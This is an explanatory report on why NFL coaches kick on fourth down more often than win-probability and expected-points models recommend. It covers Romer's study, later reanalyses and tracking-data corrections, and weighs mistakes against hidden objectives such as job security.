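# Mistake or hidden objective: why football coaches depart from the calculated best choice, and what AI systems can infer from such departures

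## The fourth-down choice and how its best answer is calculated

In American football, a team that has used three of its four plays without gaining the ten yards it needs must decide what to do with the last one. It can kick the ball or run another ordinary play to try to keep possession. Coaches in the National Football League (NFL), the top professional league in the United States, have usually kicked. Since the 1970s, most people who have calculated the odds have concluded that coaches kick too often and lose some games because of it.

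Why coaches would do this is still in dispute. The calculations may be wrong, the coaches may be mistaken, or they may want something the calculations leave out, such as keeping their jobs. Anyone who tries to infer people's aims from their choices, including AI researchers who build systems to do so, faces the same problem, because a choice such as a punt could reflect either what the person wants or a mistake in pursuing it.

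### The rules

Two teams play on a field 100 yards long. Each defends the goal line at its own end and tries to get the ball across the other one. Getting it across scores a touchdown, which is worth six points and a chance at a seventh from a short kick. The team with the ball is the offense, and the other team is the defense.

The NFL's *Football Terms* defines a down as the period from when the ball goes into play until an official declares it dead. The offense has four downs to advance ten yards. If it succeeds, it earns a new first down and has four more plays to gain another ten. "Fourth and 3" means the last of the four plays, with three yards still to gain. The yard lines count up from each goal line to 50 in the middle, so a team's own 20 is 20 yards from the goal line it defends, and the opponent's 20 is 20 yards from the one it attacks. When a first down starts less than ten yards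 from the opponent's goal line, the team needs a touchdown instead of a new first down, and the last of its four plays is called "fourth and goal".

On fourth down the offense has three options.

- It can punt, which means kicking the ball far downfield to the other team. The opponent gets possession but has a long way to go.
- It can try a field goal, a kick between the uprights behind the opponent's goal line, worth three points. After a miss the opponent usually takes over where the kicker stood.
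- It can go for it, running an ordinary play. Success brings a new first down or a touchdown. Failure gives the opponent the ball on the spot.

After a touchdown or a field goal, the scoring team kicks the ball off to the other side. All the calculations below include this small disadvantage of scoring. The game has four 15-minute quarters. The second half starts with a new kickoff, but the second quarter continues from where the first ended.

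### Expected points, win probability and the break-even probability

Much of what is at stake in a fourth-down choice is field position, so the scoreboard is a poor guide. A punt, for example, can be a good play even though it scores nothing. To compare the options, an analyst has to assign a numerical value to situations in which nobody has scored yet.

The older measure is expected points, the average future scoring margin for the team with the ball in a given situation. Most analysts count only as far as the next score. *Moving from Machine Learning to Statistics* (2024), for example, defines expected points as the expected net points through the next scoring event or the end of the half. A team near its own goal line has negative expected points because its opponent is more likely to score next. Virgil Carter and Robert Machol published an early version in 1971, using games from 1969.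 The NFL still publishes expected-points figures, from a model that uses down, distance and field position.

Expected points give every point equal weight, which makes them a poor guide late in a game. Suppose a team trails by two with seconds left. A certain field goal would win the game. A three-sevenths chance of a seven-point touchdown also averages three points, but the team would lose more often than not. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2023) therefore call expected points "the wrong objective function" in *Analytics, have some humility*. They and most current analysts instead use win probability, the estimated chance that a team wins the game from a given situation.

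Win probability has to be estimated with a statistical model, because no exact situation recurs often enough for us to simply count how many teams went on to win. Brill and colleagues fitted their model to 229,635 first-down plays from the 2006 to 2021 seasons. It predicts whether the team with the ball will win from the score, the time left, the field position, the remaining timeouts and the bookmakers' pre-game forecast. Some models still use expected points, such as the one in *nflWAR* (2018), where one input is the current lead plus the expected points of the situation.

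With such a model in hand, each fourth-down option gets a value. A punt is worth one minus the opponent's win probability at the place where the punt will probably leave it. A field-goal attempt is worth a weighted average of the win probabilities after a make and after a miss. Going for it works the same way. If $p$ is the chance of success, $S$ the value of the situation after success and $F$ the value after failure, then

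$$\text{value of going for it} = pS + (1-p)F.$$

The NFL's *Introducing the Next Gen Stats Decision Guide* works through a real case. In December 2020, the Indianapolis Colts were tied 20–20 with Houston with 3:21 left and faced fourth and 1 on Houston's 36-yard line. Tracking data showed that they needed about a quarter of a yard. The league's model estimated that they had an 81% chance of converting the fourth down and a 42% chance of making a 54-yard field goal. After accounting for the win probability following each outcome, it gave them a 69% chance of winning the game if they went for it and 56% if they tried the field goal. The Colts went for it, converted, and scored the winning touchdown five plays later, although one good result is not evidence that the choice was right.

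The chance of success is usually the shakiest number in the sum, so it helps to turn the question round and ask how high it would need to be. The break-even probability is the chance of success at which going for it and kicking are equally good. If $K$ is the value of the kick, setting the two equal gives

$$p^* = \frac{K-F}{S-F}.$$

Going for it is better whenever the real chance of success is above $p^*$. The formula works in either points or win probability. The gap between the break-even chance and the estimated chance also shows how secure the verdict is. With an estimate of 64% and a break-even of 60%, slightly different data could easily reverse the verdict, but with a break-even of 20%, going for it would still be better even if the estimate were far too high.

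### Romer's calculation

The dispute centres on *Do Firms Maximize?* (2005), a study by David Romer, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley. Romer set out to find the best fourth-down choice at every point on the field and compare it with what teams did. The *Journal of Political Economy* published the study in 2006.

Romer used play-by-play records of 732 games, nearly all the regular-season games of 1998, 1999 and 2000, and restricted the main analysis to first quarters. Early in a game, the score hardly affects how a team ought to play, and the clock matters little because play continues from the first quarter into the second. Romer could therefore compare choices by expected points, which are a less reliable stand-in for winning late in games.

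The first job was to value a first down at each yard line. Romer defined 101 situations: a first down on each of the 99 yard lines, and two kinds of kickoff. The value $V$ of a situation is the long-run average of the points the team with the ball will score minus those its opponent will score, for two evenly matched, average teams. Unlike the usual measure, it does not stop at the next score. The values hang together through a recursion:

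$$V_{\text{now}} = \text{average of } (P + B \cdot V_{\text{next}}).$$

Here $P$ is the net points scored before the next situation arises, and $B$ is 1 if the same team has the ball in that situation and −1 if the other team does. The minus sign is needed because a situation's value to one team is the negative of its value to the other.

Each of the 101 unknown values is defined by the others, so they have to be solved for together. One way is to start by setting them all to zero. The formula then values each situation at the average points scored before the next one. Those averages go back into the formula to produce new ones, and the process repeats until the values stop changing. Romer instead used instrumental variables, a regression technique, on the 11,112 first-quarter situations in the records, and notes that the two procedures give numerically identical answers.

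The raw estimates were noisy and often implied that a first down lost value as a team moved closer to scoring. That is hard to believe, so Romer required the values to follow a smooth curve along the field. A first down on a team's own 1-yard line is worth an estimated −1.6 points. The value rises to zero at about the 15, where a team should be indifferent between having the ball and letting its opponent have it in the same position. From there it rises by about a point every 18 yards and reaches 5.55 points on the opponent's 1.

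Receiving a kickoff is worth 0.6 points. Because a team that scores has to kick off next, a field goal is worth 2.4 points rather than three, and a touchdown is worth about 6.4. These values are specific to the period they were calculated from. The league redesigned the kickoff in 2024 and has changed its rules since, as Sports Illustrated's *Explaining Five New NFL Rules for 2026 Season* reports.

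Valuing kicks was simpler. For all 2,560 first-quarter punts and field-goal attempts, including blocked and botched ones, Romer averaged the points scored plus the value of the situation the kick led to. From a team's own 10 to midfield, kicking is worth about 2.1 points more than handing over the ball on the spot, the equivalent of a 38-yard punt. The advantage shrinks to 1.5 points around the opponent's 33, because a field goal from there is unlikely to succeed and a punt gains little ground.

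The value of going for it was harder to estimate because teams hardly ever tried it. The first quarters included only 118 attempts, too few for a separate estimate at each combination of field position and yards to go. Romer therefore used the 4,733 third-down plays, which are also attempts to gain the remaining yards, and calculated what each result would have been worth on fourth down, when a play that falls short gives the ball to the opponent. Away from the opponent's goal line, teams gained the yards they needed 64% of the time with 1 yard to go, 44% with 5 yards and 34% with 10.

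This substitution is the step in the method most open to doubt, since both teams might play differently when the offense has no further chance. To check it, Romer gathered 1,338 real fourth-down attempts from all parts of the game except the last two minutes of each half. Their average outcome differed from the third-down prediction by only 0.006 points. This is only partly reassuring, because coaches chose when to make these attempts, and may have done so because the odds looked good or because they were desperate.

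Combining these calculations gives, for each spot on the field, a cutoff in yards to go below which going for it beats kicking. The cutoff is about 4 yards in a team's own half. It rises past midfield to 9.8 yards at the opponent's 33, where kicking helps least, then drops to 4 yards at the 21, where field goals become reliable. From the opponent's 5 to the goal line, going for it is better on average at any distance.

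One can almost check this advice by hand, though it sounds reckless to anyone brought up on the game. On fourth and 3 or 4 at midfield, a team that goes for it has about an even chance of succeeding, so each side is about equally likely to end up with a first down. The play gains around 6 yards on average, which gives the team that tried a slight edge. If the team punts, the opponent will typically start near its own 14, where a first down is worth roughly nothing to either side, so going for it is slightly better.

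### Fourth and goal on the 2

The clearest case comes two yards from the opponent's goal line, early in a game. A field goal from there is close to certain, so $K$ is 2.4 points. A touchdown gives $S$ = 6.4. Failure leaves the opponent with a first down two yards from its own goal line, one of the worst places on the field to have the ball. On Romer's curve, that position is worth roughly −1.5 points to the opponent, so $F$ is about +1.5 for the team that failed. Failing therefore leaves the team less than a point worse off than kicking.

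The break-even probability is then

$$p^* = \frac{2.4-1.5}{6.4-1.5} \approx 18\%.$$

Teams score from there about 45% of the time. At that rate, going for it is worth 0.45 × 6.4 + 0.55 × 1.5, or about 3.7 points, against 2.4 for the kick. Romer estimates that each extra point early in a game adds about 2.3 percentage points to the chance of winning, so going for it raises that chance by about 3 percentage points, a large gain for one play. Teams in the sample faced this choice nine times and kicked every time.

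Nine cases are few, and nobody should rest an argument about coaches in general on them. They do make one thing easy to see, which is how wrong the estimate would have to be. The true chance of scoring would need to be less than half of what the records show before the kick became the better choice. Two other short-distance cases in Romer's data have similarly wide margins:

| Situation | Break-even | Estimated success | Gain in win probability from going for it | What teams did |
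|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth and goal on the 2 | 18% | 45% | about 3 points | Kicked every time |
| Fourth and goal on the 1 | 16% | 62% | about 5 points | Kicked about half the time |
| Fourth and 1, opponent's 35 to 40 | 39% | 64% | about 2.5 points | Kicked about half the time |

### What teams did, and what it cost them

Across the whole field, Romer found 1,068 first-quarter fourth downs on which going for it was better on average. Teams kicked on 959 of them, or 90%. On the 1,604 fourth downs where kicking was better, they went for it 9 times. Over most of the field, teams usually kicked even with one yard to gain.

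The direction of these departures is more informative than the size of the gap. These coaches almost never went for it when they should have kicked, and nearly always kicked when they should have gone for it. Carelessness or guessing would produce errors in both directions, so whatever explains their choices has to favor kicking.

Researchers using other methods have found the same tendency. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023) describes a near-universal consensus in the literature that NFL teams have been too conservative on fourth down. Brill and colleagues, who criticize analysts for claiming too much certainty, studied plays from the 2018 to 2022 seasons on which their model's recommendation held up when they refitted it to resampled data. Coaches made the recommended choice on 91% of the plays where it was to kick and 49% of those where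 it was to go for it.

Each team loses little by being too cautious on fourth down. In Romer's sample, a team passed up a worthwhile attempt about 0.66 times per first quarter and gave away an average of 0.35 points each time. That makes 0.23 points per first quarter, or about half a percentage point of win probability. Romer multiplied this by roughly four to estimate a whole-game loss of 2.1 percentage points. The estimate is rough because the first-quarter values don't account for the score or the clock. Later play supports it, since teams were almost as cautious after the first quarter, going for it on 966 of the 3,555 fourth downs where the first-quarter analysis favoured it. Over the 16-game season of the time, the loss comes to slightly more than one win every three seasons, which Romer calls "modest (though not trivial)".

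### Why economists took an interest

A gain of one win every three years is small, but Romer's main interest was the assumption that firms maximise profits. Economists have rarely tested this assumption directly, because a large firm's decisions are complicated and its data are hard to get. They have instead argued that a firm that fails to maximise profits loses business to better-run rivals or is taken over by a buyer who can run it better, and that owners replace managers who waste their money. Milton Friedman compared this process to natural selection. It can work even if no manager understands the theory, as long as those who choose badly do not last.

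"We believe, we teach our students repeatedly" that the pressures on firms to maximise are very strong, Romer remarks in *Strategies on fourth down from a mathematical point of view*. Football offers an unusually clean test of this belief. A fourth-down call affects a team's profits almost entirely through its effect on winning, so the aim is simple, and detailed records exist of every decision. The selection pressure also looks strong. Head coaches earned about $3 million a year on average at the time, and more than a fifth of them left their posts each year. The same decisions come up every week in front of rivals, who could easily copy a coach who found a better way. Competition should remove poor decision-makers here if it does so anywhere, yet coaches who kicked when they should have gone for it were not losing their jobs to coaches who knew better.

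It is uncertain how far the lesson applies beyond football, because Romer studied one kind of decision and says there is no evidence either way on whether it is an isolated lapse. A study from the same year hints at where such lapses might occur. In *An Economist Sells Bagels*, Levitt (2006) followed a company through thirteen years and more than 80,000 deliveries of bagels and donuts. The company was extremely good at judging how many to deliver to each customer on a given day, but it charged too little throughout and gave up a substantial share of its potential profit. Levitt attributes this difference to feedback, since the company could use leftovers or an empty box to adjust the quantity every day but had nothing comparable for the price.

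Fourth downs fall between the two. The decision recurs constantly, like the deliveries, but a coach who punts never finds out how the other choice would have turned out. *Do football teams punt too much?* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, noted early on that no one sees the first down a team might have made if it hadn't punted, while everyone can see a failed attempt and assign blame for it.

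### Four explanations

In this report, the benchmark is the choice a statistical model ranks best, and a deviation is a choice that differs from it. Researchers have offered four main explanations for coaches' deviations.

1. The benchmark is wrong: the model misjudges the odds or leaves out something that bears on winning, and the kick was the better choice after all.
2. Coaches make mistakes: they want to win, and they kick because they misjudge the chances or reason badly about them.
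3. Coaches protect their careers: a failed attempt brings blame that a punt does not, so they accept a lower chance of winning in return for a safer job.
4. Coaches dislike risk: they prefer a steady chance of winning to a gamble that could push it sharply up or down during the game, even when the gamble is better on average.

Romer considered several versions of the first explanation, including private information and momentum, and rejected them. The remaining explanations were that coaches pursue something other than winning or that they try to win but do so imperfectly. Romer did not claim to settle which was right, but he suggested that how football strategy later developed would provide evidence.

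A mistake is a choice that serves the chooser's own objective worse than an available alternative, because of a false belief or faulty reasoning. A hidden objective is something the chooser pursues that the benchmark leaves out. A coach who punts to stay employed may be choosing well given that goal, and seeing a chart of break-even probabilities would not change the coach's decision.

Dislike of risk can be a hidden objective or a mistake, and a coach would make the same call in either case. Romer points out that people may avoid gambles over their chances because they really do mind the uncertainty, which would be a hidden objective. They may also be mistakenly applying an everyday rule about avoiding risk to a setting where it does not serve them.

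## The view that the calculation is wrong

Coaches know things that fourth-down models leave out, such as whether the ball is an inch or a yard and a half short of a first down, which blockers are hurt, and which play they would call. Some models omit even obvious factors. According to its documentation, nfl4th, a free software package for fourth-down research, leaves the kicker and the weather out of its field-goal model and the punter and the returner out of its punt model. If coaches use their extra knowledge well, some of their deviations are good decisions that the benchmark wrongly counts as mistakes.

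The success rate when teams go for it on fourth down may also not apply to the fourth downs on which they kicked. Romer used third-down plays instead, which works only if both teams play third and fourth down in much the same way.

### What coaches know

Romer agrees that a team should not follow the averages mechanically, since it knows about the players on both sides, the kickers and the weather. But that knowledge does not easily explain why the choices were so lopsided. In the offense's own half, going for it was better on average on 512 first-quarter fourth downs, but teams went for it on only 7 of them. For nearly all those kicks to be right, coaches would have to have known almost every time that their chances were well below average. Their chances on the few remaining plays would then have to be far above average, so teams that went for it should have done much better than third-down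 results predict.

They did about as well as predicted. When Romer adjusted for the score and the bookmakers' forecast, they did slightly worse, by the equivalent of one percentage point of success.

Outsiders can also measure some of what coaches know, including team strength, which makes little difference to the chance of a first down when the distance is short. Inpredictable's *4th and 1 Conversion Rate and Team Strength* (2013) puts the chance of gaining the last yard at about 68% for evenly matched teams and 65% to 66% for a team that bookmakers expect to lose by seven points.

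Romer's test has a weakness, though, because some of the attempts came from teams with little choice but to go for it. A research note from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, found that the average team going for it on fourth and 5 was a 1.7-point underdog. Attempts by weak or desperate teams could lower the average result and hide any skill coaches show in choosing when to go for it the rest of the time.

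Daly-Grafstein, in *Correcting for preferential bias in NFL fourth-down decision making*, found signs of both effects in the 2014 to 2021 seasons. When coaches had a real choice, they tended to go for it when the chance of success was better than the recorded facts would suggest. When the state of the game forced them to try, the chance tended to be worse than those facts would suggest. Success rates taken from actual attempts are therefore too high for fourth and short and too low for fourth and long. Romer's main estimates avoid this particular bias because they come from third downs, when teams nearly always try for the yards. Models that learn from fourth-down attempts exaggerate the case for going for it on fourth and short, where it looks most attractive.

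### Adams's reanalysis

The most direct challenge to Romer came from Christopher Adams of the US Federal Trade Commission. In *Estimating the Value of “Going For It” (When No One Does)*, Adams (2006) used Romer's data and values for field position and changed only the chance of success, estimating it in three other ways.

One approach used real fourth-down attempts and corrected for how coaches select them. It used a Heckman selection model, which fits two equations together. The first predicts whether a team goes for it, based on the score, time, field position and other factors, and the second predicts whether the attempt succeeds. The model also estimates the correlation between the unexplained parts of the two. If coaches were acting on good private information, attempts that were unlikely according to the first equation should succeed unusually often.

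Adams fitted this to 11,358 fourth downs, including 1,332 attempts, and found a correlation of −0.04 with a standard error of 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. Coaches may still have known something useful, because a single correlation could hide the two opposite effects that Daly-Grafstein later found. But with a correlation this small, the correction changed little. The adjusted success rates were almost always below the third-down rates, but the gap was less than 1.5 percentage points according to Adams's introduction, or no more than 2 according to the body of the paper. On Romer's figures, a gap of 2 points would lower the cutoff for going for it in a team's own half by only about half a yard.

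Adams also simulated 535 fourth-down attempts in the video game *Madden NFL 07*, varying the teams, field position and distance. Adams had to call the plays by hand because the game's computer-controlled coaches also hardly ever went for it. In Adams's preferred version, where the defense crowds the line when the offense needs a yard or less, success rates were as much as 8 percentage points below those on real third downs. A drop that large would cut Romer's own-half cutoff from about 4 yards to about 2. But the difference was not statistically significant, and Adams calls the game a black box because it is unclear what data determine the results of its plays.

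The remaining approach, a game-theoretic model, is the only one of the three that makes coaches' choices in their own half look right. It starts from the fact that a team can still kick after failing on third down but not after failing on fourth. Getting the first down therefore matters more on fourth down, and a long gain matters relatively less. Romer had worked out an example for a team on its own 30 with 2 yards to go. Compared with gaining nothing, a 15-yard gain is worth 1.4 times as much as a 2-yard gain on third down, and 1.2 times as much on fourth.

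The offense should respond by choosing safer plays, and the defense by preparing for them. Romer argued that these adjustments would roughly cancel out, because neither side has much more control over the result than the other. Adams tried to calculate the net effect instead.

In the model, the offense chooses to pass or run while the defense prepares for one or the other. A successful pass gains 15 yards, and a successful run gains just enough for the first down. Each team mixes its choices so that the other cannot gain by favoring one option (a mixed-strategy equilibrium). Adams also assumed that a pass against a defense expecting a run succeeds as often as a run against a defense expecting a pass. Under these assumptions, third-down plays alone are enough to calculate a success rate for fourth down.

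The resulting conversion rates near a team's own goal line are so low that they would make punting clearly the right choice. On fourth and 1 at a team's own 25, the model gives a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 31%, although teams gained the yard on 64% of third-and-1 plays. At the 15, the estimate is slightly negative, and Adams treats it as zero.

The assumption that does the work is that both teams play this equilibrium on each down, because a change in play-calling is the only thing in the model that can make fourth downs harder than third. Yet even if one grants the assumption, it cannot produce a drop this large. Adams's final formula can be rearranged as

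$$S_4 = (S_P + rS_R)\,\frac{1+r\rho^2}{(1+r\rho)^2} \;\ge\; \frac{S_P + rS_R}{1+r}.$$

Here $S_4$ is the predicted success rate on fourth down, and $S_P$ and $S_R$ are the success rates of passes and runs on third down. $\rho$ is the ratio of the value of a successful pass to that of a successful run on fourth down, and $r$ depends on how often teams pass on third down and on what passes and runs are worth there. Both $\rho$ and $r$ are positive as long as a first down is worth more than a kick, which is true everywhere on the field under Romer's values.

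The right-hand side is a weighted average of the two third-down rates, so the predicted fourth-down rate cannot be lower than the worse of them. Negative rates are impossible, and rates of 21% to 31% are very hard to reconcile with a 64% success rate on third and 1. The low estimates therefore probably come from an error in the inputs or the computation. Adams reports that third-down success hardly varies along the field and that it is difficult to say exactly what drives the results.

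Even if this model is right, it only partly supports coaches, because it still implies that teams go for it too rarely around midfield and inside the opponent's 20. Brill and colleagues also note that the success rate has not fallen as teams have gone for it more often, which is evidence against the idea that fourth downs are much harder than they look.

### Momentum

Romer's calculation would understate the harm of a failed attempt if failure encouraged the opponent and disheartened the team that tried it. Romer tested for this by looking at the three situations that followed each of 636 plays that went very badly for the offense and 628 that ended in a touchdown. The results did not differ reliably from normal. The largest effect was the opposite of what this view predicts, with teams doing slightly better than average just after a very bad play.

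Other researchers disagree about momentum in general. NY1's *Momentum is real in football* (2023) reports that Roebber and Burlingame studied ten years of NFL games and found far more streakiness than chance would produce. But Hansen (2014) cites a 2012 paper from the Sloan sports analytics conference, which found that big defensive plays do not substantially affect how a team's offense performs afterwards.

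The 2012 finding is closer to the fourth-down question, but streaks can arise because one team is better than the other on the day, so they do not show that a particular failure caused what followed. Momentum should also encourage a team whose attempt succeeds. It would justify punting only if a failure hurt considerably more than a success helped, and none of these studies shows that.

### The missing inches

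The best-documented flaw in the benchmark is that official records round the distance to whole yards. "Fourth and 1" can mean anything from an inch to just under two yards, so the coach can judge the distance more precisely than an analyst working from these records. Adams noticed this in 2006 and suspected it mattered a great deal, but could not measure it.

That became possible after the league put tracking chips in players' shoulder pads and in the ball. Lopez (2019), in *Bigger data, better questions, and a return to fourth down behavior*, used the ball's position to find the exact distance on fourth downs from 2017 to 2019. On plays recorded as fourth and 1, teams that went for it typically needed 0.70 yards, while teams that kicked needed 0.98. With inches to go, teams went for it about 70% of the time and succeeded on about 79% of attempts. At the long end of fourth and 1, they went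 for it about 30% of the time and succeeded on about 55%. Coaches who seemed to treat identical situations differently were therefore partly responding to real differences in distance.

Michael Lopez, who worked for the NFL, used this to check an estimate he had published with Yam earlier in 2019. To estimate what would have happened if teams that kicked had gone for it, Yam and Lopez first estimated how likely a team was to go for it in each situation, using 17 recorded variables such as the score, the time and the yard line. They then matched fourth downs on which teams kicked with similar ones on which teams went for it, and compared the teams' win probabilities afterwards. They concluded that excessive caution reduced a team's wins by about 0.4 a year.

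Matching makes plays alike only in the ways the records capture, and here it widened a difference they miss, the exact distance to go. If two teams face what looks like the same fourth and 1, in a situation where coaches usually kick, and one goes for it, a likely reason is that the ball was only inches short. Among plays where an attempt looked unlikely, Lopez found that teams that went for it were more than half a yard closer than teams that kicked, compared with an average gap of only 0.28 yards across all fourth-and-1 plays.

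Repeating the analysis with rounded distances for 2017 to 2019 gave a potential gain of 0.35 wins per team per year. With exact distances, that gain fell to 0.22 wins, and the average gain in win probability from going for it instead of kicking fell from 3.8 percentage points to 2.2, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 3.4.

The strongest evidence that the benchmark was partly wrong is that one overlooked variable, which every coach could see, accounted for about 40% of the apparent loss. Other variables may also be missing, such as the play the coach has in mind. Brill and colleagues give the example of the Philadelphia Eagles' "tush push", a short-yardage play that succeeds far more often than the league average but that public data do not identify in advance. However, omitted variables do not necessarily all favor the coaches, and Lopez allows that the estimate of the remaining loss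 could be too low for other reasons.

### How much certainty the models can offer

Even a model with the right variables has to learn from limited data. The first-down plays that Brill and colleagues used came from only 4,101 games, and every play in a game shares the same final result. They estimate that the plays therefore contain about half as much information as the same number of independent plays would.

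To measure the resulting uncertainty, they built 101 alternative datasets by randomly resampling games, and drives within games. They refitted the whole decision model to each dataset and counted how many refitted models agreed with the original recommendation. They called a recommendation confident if at least 83% agreed and uncertain if fewer than 67% did. Of all fourth downs from 2018 to 2022, 48% had a confident recommendation, 27% had an uncertain one, and the rest fell between the two thresholds.

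In the third quarter of a 2023 game against the Colts, the Patriots were four points behind and faced fourth down with 3 yards to go, 17 yards from the goal line. A widely followed public model by the analyst Ben Baldwin estimated that going for it added 3.6 percentage points to the chance of winning, and Baldwin labelled it a strong recommendation. Brill and colleagues' model put the gain at 1.1 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −4 to 5. The field goal came out ahead in 44% of the refitted models, so a coach who kicked there would not clearly have made a mistake.

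The size of an estimated advantage does not show how certain it is. In a 2022 game, the same method rated a Baltimore punt better by only 1.3 points, but most of the refitted models also ranked the punt first. In another game that year, it rated a Chicago field goal better by 4.2 points, but 40% of the refitted models ranked going for it higher. Critics who grade coaches by the size of the estimated loss can therefore blame them for decisions where the data do not show which choice was better.

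The true uncertainty is larger than these figures suggest, since refitting a model cannot reveal errors that every version of it shares. In *Moving from Machine Learning to Statistics*, Brill and other colleagues show one such error: standard expected-points models overstate the prospects of an average team, because good teams run more plays and score more on each drive. The effect on fourth-down advice is unclear, because overvaluing a first down near the opponent's goal line favors going for it, while overvaluing field position in general favors punting. When Romer tested for a related bias by dropping the third of games with the clearest favorites, the values changed by no more than 0.08 points, except at a team's own 1- and 2-yard lines.

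More recent comparisons have not produced an agreed benchmark. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) compares a win-probability model from the broadcaster ESPN with an open-source one on four NFL games. ESPN's model did better on average by two standard measures of forecasting accuracy, while the open-source model did better by the measure the article proposes. Four games are far too few to establish which model is better, but they show that respectable models can give different answers.

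A team that rarely goes for it on fourth down isn't necessarily departing from the calculated best choice, because it can keep facing fourth downs on which kicking is right. In PFF's *Identifying the NFL’s most and least aggressive teams on fourth down*, the Seattle Seahawks have the fewest fourth-down attempts, yet their choices agree with the company's model.

### Where the deviation survives

How much these corrections matter depends on where the ball is, because an error that reverses a close recommendation may not change a clear one. In a team's own half, by Romer's figures, a successful attempt is worth about 4.2 points more than handing over the ball, and a kick is worth about 2.1 points more, so the attempt needs about a 50% chance of success to break even.

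The average success rate of 64% with a yard to go is comfortably above that, but Lopez's exact distances show that the rate varies widely within fourth and 1. Teams with inches to go succeed about 79% of the time and should clearly go for it, while teams at the long end succeed about 55% of the time, which is barely enough. With 3 or 4 yards to go, the chance is already close to 50%, so even a small correction could change which choice is better. The comparison is rough, since it combines values from around 2000 with success rates from two decades later. Still, it suggests that many of the 505 own-half kicks that Romer counted as deviations gave up little or nothing.

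The case against the coaches is much stronger past midfield. On fourth and 1 between the opponent's 35 and 40, even the 55% rate is well above the 39% needed to break even. The margins are even wider on fourth and goal from the 1 or 2, and none of the corrections comes close to eliminating them.

Coaches go for it more readily past midfield. Romer's counts imply that they did so on about 18% of the occasions there when it was the better choice, against 1% in their own half. BYU News' *Risk it or kick it* describes later research which found that coaches take more risks in the opponent's territory, but still fewer than win-probability models recommend. The deviation is therefore clearer past midfield, but more frequent in a team's own half, where the benchmark is less secure.

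Lopez's corrected figure of 0.22 wins a year, or about one win every four or five seasons, is the best available estimate of what teams lost through caution in the late 2010s. Uncertainty in the models does not account for this caution, because coaches kicked on about half of the plays where Brill and colleagues were confident that going for it was the better choice.

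## The view that coaches make mistakes

The simplest reading of the clear cases, such as the field goals from the 2-yard line, is that the coaches were trying to win but misjudged how to do it. Romer thought this possible because many skills matter more than statistics in running a football team, and someone without statistical training has no obvious reason to think it would help. Such a coach relies on experience and intuition, and Romer suggested two ways these could lead to too much kicking. Caution serves people well in most of life, so a coach may also be cautious in a game where only the chance of winning counts. A coach who dislikes risk may also remember failed gambles better than successful ones, and so underestimate the chance of success.

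Some coaches who responded to Romer gave reasons that fit this account. They tend to see the fourth-down call as more art than science, according to Scientific American. Bleacher Report quotes Mike Sherman, then head coach of the Green Bay Packers, who worried that after a failed attempt on the road "the momentum is going to change over to the other team". If this concern about winning was his real reason for kicking, and Romer is right that momentum hardly matters, then some of his kicks were mistakes. But public explanations are weak evidence, because a coach who punted to avoid blame probably wouldn't say so.

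Romer also warned that the mistakes would have to be large. On fourth and 1 between the opponent's 35 and 40, the success rate is so far above break-even that a coach who kicked only out of pessimism would have to underestimate it by 25 percentage points, even though teams run the play every week.

Near the goal line, a smaller oversight could explain why coaches kick. On fourth and goal from the 2, kicking a field goal and going for the touchdown yield about the same immediate points on average. A coach who overlooked the poor field position that the opponent inherits after a failed attempt would consider the two choices about equal, and a little caution would then favor the kick. This oversight can't explain punts at midfield, where the kicking team gives up the ball purely for field position.

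### Failures earlier in the same game

If memorable failures distort coaches' estimates, coaches should become more cautious after such a failure. *Updating Beliefs Based on Observed Performance* (Roach and Owens, 2024) used NFL play-by-play data to examine how fourth-down choices changed after a team's earlier fourth-down successes and failures in the same game. Coaches responded more strongly to failures than to successes, and their response to failures seems to have made their later choices worse. Roach and Owens attribute this to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.

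It is tempting to treat the stronger reaction to failure as the error in itself. However, a coach who expects to succeed *should* learn more from failing, because failure is the more surprising result. Suppose the coach puts the chance of success at $m$, and the true chance varies between opponents with a standard deviation of $s$. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, the estimate should then change as follows:

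$$\text{after a success: } m + \frac{s^2}{m}, \qquad \text{after a failure: } m - \frac{s^2}{1-m}.$$

With $m$ at 64%, a failure deserves almost twice the reaction that a success does.

The size of the reaction is a better test. Team strength has little effect on the chance of gaining the last yard, which suggests that the true chance varies little between opponents. Even if $s$ were 5 percentage points, one failure should lower the estimate only from 64% to about 63.3%. A drop that small should not change a clear decision, so a coach who stops making clearly favorable attempts after one failure is probably overreacting.

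A punt that looks like a mistake may still be a reasonable response to what the coach saw when an earlier play failed. The blockers may have been overpowered, which could easily happen again, or the runner may just have slipped. Play-by-play records leave out these details.

Roach and Owens found that the effect came mainly from coaches with a background in coaching offense. They suggest that these coaches are more involved in the details of fourth-down plays and perhaps more accountable for them. Closer involvement could make a failure more vivid, but it could also help a coach diagnose what went wrong. Greater accountability could make a coach want to avoid blame for a second failure, which would be a hidden objective.

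When a coach stays cautious after a game is over, what he learned about that day's opponent cannot explain it. Football Perspective's *Coaches corner learning the wrong lessons from failure* describes such a case. Mike Smith, who coached the Atlanta Falcons, had been one of the more enlightened coaches on fourth down, but he became more timid after two attempts failed in a playoff game against the New York Giants. The article presents Smith as the best illustration of the pattern, so his case is weak evidence of how common the pattern is.

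### Narrow losses

A sharper test would look at how coaches react to something that carries almost no information about their strategy, such as whether they narrowly won or narrowly lost. A missed shot or a lucky bounce can turn a one-point win into a one-point loss, so the two results provide nearly the same evidence about how good a team's strategy was. A coach who is only trying to learn should respond to them in nearly the same way.

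*Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, by Lefgren, Platt and Price, applied this idea to football in its 2011 version and to professional basketball in the version published in 2015. One of the three describes the basketball results in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*. Across more than 20,000 games, coaches were 17 percent more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. Yet teams that lost by one point had nearly the same records over the previous five games and the next five as teams that won by one.

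The basketball study also used free throws, the unguarded shots a team receives after certain fouls. A coach has almost no influence over how well the other team shoots them. But when opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the starters for the next game. The effect is small, but there would be none if coaches responded only to useful information. Meier, Flepp and Franck later confirmed the line-up result in *Replication* (2023).

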